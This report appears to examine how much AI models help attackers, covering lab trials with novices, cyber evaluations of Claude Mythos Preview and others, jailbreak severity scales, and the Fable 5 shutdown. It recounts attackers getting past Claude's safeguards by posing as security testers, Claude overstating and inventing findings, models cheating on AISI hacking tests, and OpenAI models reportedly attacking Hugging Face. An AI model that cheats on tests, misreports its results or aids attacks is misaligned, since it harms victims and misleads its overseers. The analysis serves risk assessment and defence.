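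AISI found a similar effect for planning. It asked people without expertise to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. Those with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. AISI scored the protocols out of ten, and any that scored below five lacked at least one essential component. Its staff tested some protocols in a laboratory to check the scores.

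This figure is also an odds ratio, and AISI gives no success rate for either group. If 10% of people succeeded without a model, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 34% succeeded with one, more than a threefold improvement. If 50% succeeded without a model, it would mean that 82% succeeded with one, less than a twofold improvement.

AISI also mentions unpublished studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and says that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and no comparison with people who had only the internet. In the Active Site trial, by contrast, heavier use of models didn't predict success at growing cells. Novices who ask a model more questions may also be more persistent, so the correlation AISI reports doesn't show that the model caused their success.

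### Why the results differ

The Active Site trial and the Scale AI study both used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain the gap between their results. The main difference is that a task on a computer ends with a written answer, which a participant can copy almost unchanged from the model, while in the laboratory the participant still has to carry out the work. A mistake that would lose one mark on a test can set laboratory work back by a week.

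The tasks also differ in how much participants had to work out before they could ask for help. A beginner answering a test question is given the problem, but one looking at a dish of dying cells may not know that anything is wrong, or which of that morning's steps are worth mentioning. Participants could have shown the models photographs, but 40% of Active Site's model group never uploaded one.

Finally, each trial gave its participants some of the effort that an attacker would have to supply.

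| Trial | Effort measured | Supplied free | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | Learning, planning, choosing materials and bench work, for up to 156 hours | Equipped laboratory, materials, models without safety filters, training in safety and AI use, legal permission | Buying materials, setting up a laboratory, linking the tasks together, secrecy, months of practice |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | Research, reasoning and coding, for up to 13 hours a task | Ready-made questions, access to several models, a key paper for one task, legal permission | All laboratory work, secrecy |
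| Los Alamos | Carrying out one three-day procedure, with up to two attempts | Laboratory, prepared materials, expert help, legal permission | Choosing and buying materials, working unaided, secrecy, months of practice |
| AISI's protocol study | Writing instructions | A set goal, legal permission | Buying materials, doing the procedure, secrecy |

Most of the items given free to participants make the tasks easier than a real attack would be. An attacker would have to buy equipment without raising suspicion and might have no one to ask whether a sample had worked. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show that participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

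Some conditions made the tasks harder. Active Site barred its participants from studying at home, posting questions online or asking anyone for help, and it stopped them after eight weeks, whereas an attacker could carry on for a year. None of the trials could reproduce an attacker's motive. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and a person determined to cause harm might work much harder or much less carefully.

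### Novices or experts

All four trials studied people without expertise, and a common objection is that they studied the wrong people. A trained biologist already has the manual skills, can tell when a model is wrong and may have access to a laboratory. If that biologist lacks only a few pieces of knowledge, a model could remove the last obstacle by supplying them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts may use AI to bridge gaps between their own discipline and a neighbouring one. The Active Site result is not reassuring about experts, because inexperience was a large part of what held its participants back.

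Measuring uplift as a ratio can hide which group gains more successes. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a task from 1% to 4% and an expert's from 40% to 60%. The novice's chance quadruples and the expert's rises only by half, but the model adds 20 successes per hundred experts and three per hundred novices.

One counterargument is that there are many more novices than experts. In this example, the model adds more successes among novices than among experts if novice would-be attackers outnumber expert ones by more than about seven to one. Nobody knows the real ratio, and many people belong to neither group. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that US institutions awarded 131,500 biological and biomedical degrees in 2022. Most of those graduates have probably had more practice than Active Site's participants but far less than Evans.

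The objection is a good reason to run trials with experts, but not to dismiss the trials with novices. A trial with novices is the right test of a threat assessment's claim that AI lets a novice make a virus, and the best available one found little sign of this with mid-2025 models. In METR's account of the lessons from the Active Site trial, one of the trial's organisers argues that trials with experts will be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define, but wants researchers to start piloting them now.

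### Trials with newer models

No published trial seems to have put beginners in a laboratory with models from the second half of 2026. The recent evidence comes from tests of the models themselves. In August, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) reported that models do fairly well at drawing conclusions from experimental results and worse when a task depends on tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of the best approach. In October, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested how well models plan the assembly of DNA, the kind of task on which many of Active Site's participants went wrong, but it didn't measure whether better plans lead to better results at the bench. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of how well models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, but it doesn't involve beginners doing the experiments.

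Better planning would probably have helped the 31 people who used the wrong DNA or method, so repeating the Active Site trial today could well show a larger uplift, though how much larger is a guess. Even with a perfect plan from a model, beginners would still have to do the bench work themselves, and 17 of the 29 people with workable plans failed at that stage.

Such a repeat would also affect estimates of risk, though perhaps less than expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, presumably because an attacker has to do much more than the tasks in the trial.

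Trials are slow compared with the pace of new models. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and METR's account says a team of four spent more than a year preparing and running it. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the account gives for one well-known set of biology test questions, so the organiser sees the shortage of experienced staff as the bigger obstacle. The organiser proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check what cheaper tests show in between. Because safeguards take months to build, the organiser also wants companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed. If a trial then reveals more uplift than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards on any model it hosts.

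## Cyberattacks: the human work and failed runs behind AI results

Hacking requires no lab work, and a model can both write and carry out an attack, so people may have much less to do. They do most of the remaining work before the model starts or after it stops, so it is easy to leave out of a headline like "AI finds a flaw in a secure operating system for $50".

Such a headline can also blur the difference between a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that an attacker could abuse, and an exploit, which is code that abuses it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. It turned the flaws it had found in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A stronger model, Claude Mythos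 Preview, succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so even these exploits would have needed more work before they could harm a real user. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that the ability to build complete attacks concerned Anthropic most in its testing.

### What the $50 paid for

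When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model had made nearly all of its vulnerability discoveries "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". The technical account by Carlini and colleagues supports this claim for the search itself, but people did a lot of work around the search.

The team first chose to look mainly for memory errors in important open-source software, partly because a standard tool can confirm such errors automatically and partly because the team had long experience with them. It reused a scaffold (the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools) from earlier projects. The scaffold put each copy of the model on an isolated machine with the target's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw, and separate copies then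 worked down the list.

One target was OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The most serious flaw the model found in about a thousand runs was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines over a network. The run that found it cost under $50, and the whole search cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues give both figures and warn that the lower one "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

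The second figure is about 400 times the first, and a figure between them is also defensible. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes cost per success, a measure from the security company Irregular that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The OpenBSD search also produced several dozen lesser findings. If there were 40 findings in all, the average cost was about $500 each. That figure suits an attacker who would settle for any flaw, but for one who needs to crash OpenBSD machines, the relevant cost is the full $20,000, since the other findings may not help with that.

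Even $20,000 is an uncertain estimate of what a similar search would cost. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, there would be about a 37% chance that another thousand runs would all miss it.

| What the money paid for | Computing cost | Other effort |
|---|---|---|
| The run that found the OpenBSD flaw | Under $50 | About 999 other runs, the scaffold, human checking |
| The whole OpenBSD search | Under $20,000 | The scaffold, human checking |
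| Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video program | About $10,000 | The scaffold, human checking |
| An exploit for a known Linux flaw | Under $1,000 | Discovery of the flaw, failed attempts on other flaws |
| An exploit combining two known Linux flaws | Under $2,000 | Discovery of the flaws, failed attempts on other flaws |

The two Linux exploits began with publicly known flaws. The team gave the model a list of 100 such flaws. The model picked 40 as promising, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded. The published prices cover two of the successes. If all 40 attempts had cost $1,500 each and 21 had succeeded, the cost per success would have been about $2,900. A typical exploit may have cost less, because the team chose these two to show the model at its best.

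After a search, someone has to separate the real and serious flaws from the rest. A fresh copy of the model did the first sorting. To avoid flooding the software's maintainers with bad reports, Anthropic also hired security contractors to check reports by hand before it sent them on. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. If each review took four hours at $100 an hour (both invented figures), the 198 reviews would have cost $79,200, far more than the computing for the OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches combined. An attacker could skip most of this work, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works and can test it on a private copy of the software.

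A real flaw may still be hard to exploit. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw they describe into a working exploit. In Linux, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it had not exploited any of them after several thousand scans, because Linux has several layers of defence. If each scan cost $20, as an OpenBSD run did, 3,000 scans would have cost $60,000 without producing a remote attack. The model did write nearly a dozen exploits that each combine several flaws to give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, but an outside attacker would first need access to the machine to use them.

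Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit and had a working one by the next morning. This is good evidence that the person giving the instructions doesn't need to know how to write an exploit. It is weaker evidence about novices, because these were professional engineers at the company that built the model, and the paper doesn't report how many such requests failed. Anthropic was then offering the model only to selected partners, so an outside attacker could not have bought the $50 run.

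### Small models and the work of finding the right code

The security firm AISLE soon replied that the model mattered less than Anthropic's results suggested. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the same analysis when he tested them on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. According to AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, all eight models, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker take over certain servers. Another small model worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

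Fort concludes that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which has human security expertise built into it. AISLE builds such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Anthropic likewise has a commercial interest in showing that its model is exceptional.

The main objection is that AISLE had already done much of the work by showing the models where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the dispute, says the models' help included the relevant parts of the code, a description of the vulnerability and hints. *Needles and haystacks*, from another security company, Semgrep, tests how much this help matters. When Semgrep gave several models the entire file containing one of the Mythos flaws, none found it. When it gave them only the function with the flaw, they came closer, but none reliably identified the main problem until they had a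 precise description of how the flaw worked.

False alarms add to the human work. In an online discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter pointed out that AISLE's models had caught the flaw in all 18 tests but had also raised false alarms in 12 out of 18. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and one is flawed. A model that always catches the flaw but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions will seem to work perfectly if somebody has already picked out the flawed function. On the whole program, it will produce 667 reports, which would take an expert about 111 hours to check at ten minutes each.

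In response, AISLE's *System Over Model* introduces a simple tool that scans a whole codebase without being told where to look. In repeated tests, the tool detected the FreeBSD flaw even with the model that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time. This partly answers the objection, but AISLE built the tool after the flaw was public and knew what it should find. The tool also found new FreeBSD bugs that the project's maintainers confirmed. These are better evidence, because nobody could have tuned the tool to find them.

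This makes it plausible that cheap models can find serious flaws, but not that they can replace Mythos Preview in an attack, which takes more than finding a flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on tests from July 2026 in which leading American models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none.

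The dispute is partly about how much of the work to credit to the model and how much to the tool builder. For an attacker, it matters more whether the tool is available. AISLE has released its scanner as open source, so attackers can use it without repeating the work of building it.

### Who did the work in the 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic and AISLE ran their searches on copies of software, with no victim. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on real organisations. In September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. If there were five, the attackers worked on six targets for every success.

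The report's best-known figure is that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People and the model divided the work roughly as follows.

| Step | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Named the organisations to attack | Almost no part |
| Building the framework | Wrote the software that linked Claude to standard hacking tools | No stated part |
| Getting past safeguards | Posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests | Accepted the story |
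| Finding and exploiting a weakness (one example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack, in 2–10 minutes | Scanned, wrote and tested the exploit, in 1–4 hours |
| Taking data (one example) | Approved what to take, in 5–20 minutes | Searched databases and sorted the contents, in 2–6 hours |
| Checking results | Had to verify what Claude reported | Overstated findings and sometimes invented them |
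| Using the access afterwards | Apparently handed it to other teams | Wrote the records for the handover |

Anthropic estimated the model's share of the work from the pace and volume of requests and from patterns of activity. It could see only what happened on Claude, so the estimate can't include work the attackers did elsewhere, such as building the framework or checking by hand whether stolen passwords worked.

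An invented example shows how much the time spent building the framework can matter. Suppose Claude worked for 300 hours during the campaign and its operators worked for 50, so Claude did 86% of the hours. If the attackers had first spent 500 hours building the framework, Claude's share of the total falls to 35%. But the framework only has to be built once, so if the group runs ten such campaigns with it, Claude's share rises to 75%.

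Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. The campaign doesn't test that, because by Anthropic's account the group was well resourced and professionally coordinated. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, which makes the conclusion more plausible. But a less skilled group would still have to build or obtain the framework and recognise when Claude falsely reported success. Anthropic calls these false reports an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

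Critics complained that the company had published too little detail for outsiders to check its account. The report names no victims and includes no technical indicators, such as network addresses or samples of the attackers' code, that other defenders could look for in their own records. There may be good reasons to protect the victims, but without these details outsiders have to take the 80–90% figure on trust. The report also omits how many people took part and how long they spent preparing, so nobody can use it to calculate what the campaign cost.

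### Tests that stop too early

Testers can also make attacks look harder than they are by doing too little elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. If they give an agent one attempt, a basic scaffold and a small budget, it may score low mainly because of those limits.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small amount of computing. They used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, on puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. In one attempt, the basic agent solved 58% of the 36 test puzzles on average. Wei and colleagues then tried five ways to improve it without help from a stronger model or a human expert:

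- giving it more attempts at each puzzle
- letting it take more steps in each attempt
- having it rewrite its instructions after a failure
- training it on its own successful attempts
- having it redesign its own workflow

The best method was to have the agent rewrite its instructions after each failure, which worked better than simply trying again. With eight hours on a single high-end processor, costing under $36, this method increased the number of puzzles solved by more than 40%, from about 21 to at least 29.

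Much of the gain comes from repetition. If every puzzle had the same 58% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the rate to 82%. Real puzzles differ in difficulty, so a second attempt helps less than that, but the comparison is still between one attempt and several. That is the right comparison for some attacks. An attacker working on a downloaded program can start again freely and can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked. On a live system that locks an account after several wrong passwords, the attacker may get only one chance. Wei and colleagues found that a small computing budget helped much less in that situation.

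*The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei's summary for general readers, describes the range of possible improvements as a "bubble" around the model that an ordinary test misses. The estimate of the bubble's size is probably too low, since a real attacker could also add tools, use a better model or correct the agent by hand. But the $36 covers only processor rental, not the time researchers spent writing the software that makes the agent improve itself.

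AISI has found a similar effect with much stronger models. In March 2026 it reported that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. With the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Stopping at 10 million tokens would have saved a few dollars per attempt but missed those successes.

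AISI's *More compute, more capability* later measured how much a low token limit understates what models can do. It used the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit also makes progress look slower than it is.

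A larger token budget per attempt doesn't always reduce the total tokens needed for a successful attack. In an illustration from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt uses its whole budget, the longer attempts use 25 times as many tokens but succeed only six times as often, so each success takes about four times as many tokens. An attacker who can retry freely may do better with many short attempts, unless no short attempt can solve the task.

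Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. If a model uses a shortcut that exists only in the test, the tester may record a success that the model could not repeat against a real target.

### Networks with nobody defending them

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. No model has completed this range with a limit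 below 30 million, so a tester who set the limit at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also completed the range in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. That version also completed a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, while the earlier version had failed every time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics cite GPT-5.5's similar scores as a reason to think Anthropic exaggerated. The two models were level on the first range only until AISI tested the later version of Mythos Preview.

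These budgets may still be too small. AISI expects the models would do better with more than 100 million tokens. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven earlier models, found no point at which extra computing stopped helping.

In other respects the ranges make attacks easier. AISI chose the target and gave the model its first foothold in the network, which a real attacker would have to find, steal or buy. The networks had known types of weakness, no defenders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but does not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI's ranges still had no defenders and no penalties for setting off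 alarms.

Defenders could make a large difference because a long attack gives them many chances to notice it. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack. The chance of getting through all 32 unnoticed is 0.95^32, or about 19%. A model that completes 60% of its attempts on an undefended network would then complete only about 12%. Retrying would also be harder. On a range that resets each time, a model with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. On a real network, defenders may close the way in after the first failure.

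The 5% is invented, and nobody has published a good estimate of the real figure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. That may not last. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that leading AI systems could already sometimes alter their attack code to get past the defences on a target machine.

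The skill to run such an attack is also becoming easier to obtain. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3, which anyone can download, completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. The best closed models succeed far more often, but an attacker with many weakly defended targets could accept nine failures in ten.

The Decoder reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. The incident gives a little evidence about defended systems, but one failed attack can't show how often defenders would win, and a smaller organisation might not have had the staff or models to respond the same way.

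## Cost-of-attack ratings in computer security and the Claude Fable 5 dispute

The oldest measure of attackers' effort in computer security is the work factor, the effort needed to break a system. In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to compare it with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds needs about 317 hours on average to find it, while a computer making a million guesses a second needs about a quarter of a second.

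Saltzer and Schroeder warned that this kind of calculation isn't possible for many protections, because attackers defeat them by finding a mistake, and nobody can predict how long that will take. The same is true of jailbreaks, since nobody can list every prompt an attacker might try. A figure such as AISI's 7 hours is therefore only how long one team's search took, and another team could take less time.

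### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

Evaluators can rate an attack's difficulty even when they can't count the guesses it takes. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smartcards, they rate an attack by its "attack potential", a sum of points for what the attacker needs. A guide from IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, lists five factors. In its example, an expert can break a product within two weeks by adapting a tool from the internet. In a variant, a published tool works unchanged, and an experienced person can use it in less than a day.

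| Factor | Points | Expert adapts a tool | Experienced person runs a ready-made tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a day 0, up to a week 1, up to two weeks 2, up to a month 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity (access without anyone noticing) | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 | 0 |
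| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 3 |

At the three lowest of the standard's seven assurance levels, a product must withstand attacks rated 0 to 9 points, which the standard calls Basic. At the fourth level, it must also withstand Enhanced-Basic attacks, rated 10 to 13. A product with a flaw rated 12 points to exploit can still pass at the three lowest levels but fails at the fourth. Once the ready-made tool is public, the rating drops to 3 and the product fails at all four. In stricter tests, the attacker has Moderate or High potential, according to Common Criteria (2022), the current version of the method.

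The rules guard against some omissions common in AI testing. IPA tells evaluators to search for public tools before they score an attack and to score every route to the same flaw. It also tells them to use up-to-date information each time, because faster hardware or a new tool can lower the score. Evaluators also report some weaknesses a product is allowed to have. FMV, Sweden's defence procurement agency, requires them to list remaining flaws in the category just above the one they tested for.

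The points suit jailbreaks less well. An expert who takes 7 hours to find one scores 0 for time and 6 for expertise, for a total of 6 if the other factors are 0. An expert who takes 10 minutes gets the same score, so the points don't reflect AISI's 40-fold difference. The finder who spent 100 hours in Anthropic's contest would score 4 for time at 40 hours a week, for a total of 10. That would be enough for a system to pass at the three lowest levels. Once somebody published the jailbreak, a layman could paste it in for a score of 0, and the system would no longer pass.

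The general method puts all the attacker's work, from discovering the flaw to the final success, into one score. The smartcard version has its own tables and splits the rating into two phases, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips. The identification phase covers devising the attack and making it work once, and the exploitation phase covers repeating it on another card, given the instructions. These phases correspond closely to fixed and per-use effort.

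Evaluators still add the points for both phases. That is reasonable for smartcards, since a thief usually has to do physical work on each one. It would be misleading for a jailbreak. If finding the jailbreak scored 10 points and using it scored 0, the total would be 10, even though the attack would rate 0 for everyone after the finder.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists "open samples" as a further factor for smartcards. These are test cards whose protections the evaluator can control or whose secrets the evaluator already knows. Using one adds points to the attack's rating if a real attacker would struggle to get it. AI red teams often have similar privileges, such as accounts that the developer won't ban, but attack success rates and prices per jailbreak aren't adjusted for them.

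### Exploitability in CVSS

Software companies more often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. It combines the damage a flaw allows with its exploitability, which version 3.1 calculates as

8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV depends on how close the attacker must get to the target, AC on how complex the attack is, PR on what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and UI on whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. If anyone can exploit a flaw over the internet without an account, special conditions or a victim's help, the result is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.9, the maximum. If the same attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, AC falls from 0.77 to 0.44 and the result is 2.2.

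None of these terms measures hours, money or computing power. Scorers also assume the attacker already knows the target's weaknesses, so the score leaves out the effort of finding them. An optional adjustment reflects whether working attack code exists, but it lowers the score by at most 9%, so a flaw rated 10.0 would still get 9.1 if nobody had shown how to exploit it. Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a lookup table and adds a term for conditions on the target, but it still doesn't measure the effort of finding a flaw.

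CVSS helps a company decide which flaw to patch first, since the company has already found the flaws. A CVSS score doesn't show whether finding a flaw took an afternoon or the thousand runs that Anthropic needed for OpenBSD.

### What carries over to AI models

AI testers could adopt several Common Criteria practices without much change. They could name the attacker before scoring, score the known route that takes the least effort, and score again when a tool becomes public. They could also copy the rule that a problem counts as a vulnerability only if it defeats a protection the product is supposed to have. AI developers would then have to state in advance what their safeguards should block, which is difficult for hacking because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests.

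The points apply less well to AI models, partly because a model's outputs vary. An exploit for a software flaw usually works again on the same version of the program. A jailbreak that took an expert one day to find might work on 90% of requests or on 5%, and its attack-potential score would be the same. A useful rating would have to include the success rate and the effort needed to recognise a good answer.

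Jailbreak fixes are also less complete than software patches, which can remove the faulty code. Training a filter against a jailbreak only makes that jailbreak less likely to work. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that a model learns an approximate boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer. Better training data makes the boundary more accurate but never perfect, so an attacker may still get through by rewording the request. A fix therefore raises the effort an attack requires, but someone has to measure by how much.

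Finally, the same jailbreak can unlock help with different harms, such as malware and a biological weapon. Getting the answers may take equal effort, but the remaining work could take an hour at a computer for the malware and months in a laboratory for the weapon. A single rating for the jailbreak would hide that difference, so testers would need to rate each harm separately.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

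After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes. A high score means more danger, whereas in the Common Criteria it means more attacker effort.

| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Nothing beyond what existing tools provide |
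| Breadth | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Works within a try or two, with little prompting skill | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public, or very easy to find | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

The scorer adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, the scorer may raise the resulting level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

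Scoring skill with AI models separately from hacking skill helps distinguish jailbreaks that suit different attackers. A very elaborate prompt might produce a finished exploit that anybody could run, while a simple one might produce hints that only an expert could use. A single "skill" score might be the same for both.

The draft doesn't fully separate the two skills. It defines ease of weaponization as the human effort needed to turn a jailbreak into a running attack, which seems to include hacking work. But it also says that this axis concerns expertise with language models, and that needing an expert to sort good outputs from bad lowers capability gain. If an attacker must spend two days turning the model's output into a working exploit, one scorer might subtract for that under capability gain, another under ease of weaponization, and a third under both.

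The Log4Shell example shows how much a CJS score depends on what other tools are available. CVSS has rated the flaw 10.0, its maximum, since 2021, because the damage it can do to an unpatched system hasn't changed, but a jailbreak that reveals the flaw now has a CJS score of zero. This is sensible for judging one jailbreak, since blocking the jailbreak would take nothing away from an attacker who has a security scanner.

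But it could lead every developer to leave the same weakness unfixed. Suppose five models can find a new and dangerous flaw, and each has an easy jailbreak. If scorers count the other four jailbroken models as existing tools when rating each jailbreak, all five score zero for capability gain. The score then gives no developer a reason to fix its own jailbreak, because fixing one would achieve little, even though fixing all five would achieve a lot.

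### Whether the sum hides a barrier, and who does the scoring

Adding the scores for each axis can hide a decisive barrier. Suppose two jailbreaks, A and B, score equally on breadth and discoverability. A scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for ease of weaponization, because it gives expert-level output but only after weeks of skilled prompting. B scores 2 on both. They get the same initial level, although a novice could use only B and a well-staffed intelligence agency would much prefer A.

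Multiplying the scores, as CVSS does for exploitability, would give 0 for A and 4 for B. This would understate A's risk, because a 0 for ease means that the attack takes a lot of effort, not that it is impossible. Adding is reasonable if each point stands for a threefold increase in risk, because adding points is then equivalent to multiplying risks. But an attack that takes several weeks of work and one that takes several years would both score 0 for ease.

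Under the Common Criteria, evaluators discard a flaw before adding up any scores if nobody could exploit it in the product's intended setting. Anthropic's draft has such a cut-off only for capability gain. It also has no counterpart to the Common Criteria's "window of opportunity" factor, so account bans and monitoring are not rated on their own axis, even though they may be what stops an attacker.

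CNAS proposes four different axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that keeps working while the model carries out a long task by itself. This distinction matters greatly for hacking, and Anthropic's draft has no axis for it. Diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. None of the four axes separately measures the work needed to turn an answer into an attack, so the CNAS scheme would miss the kind of effort at issue in the Fable 5 case.

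The two proposals also differ on who should judge. In the Common Criteria, accredited laboratories do the scoring, using a method that is meant to give the same result in different laboratories. CNAS wants the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other models and assess their severity. Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks for its own review and plans to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond. A company that scores its own product has a reason to find that other tools can do the same thing. The rule against lowering the final level doesn't prevent this, because the company could give a low score for capability gain at the start.

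### How the government came to restrict Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company gave only to selected partners for defensive work, but it has stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, reports that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if AISI's jailbreak was too limited to count as universal, but "thousands of hours" alone makes the safeguards seem harder to break. FAR.AI's later random search found no universal jailbreak either.

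Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards within two days of the release. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the matter during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities of all leading models worried him. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

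Amazon's statement contains no technical information. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security threat. In a letter Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models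 for everyone that evening.

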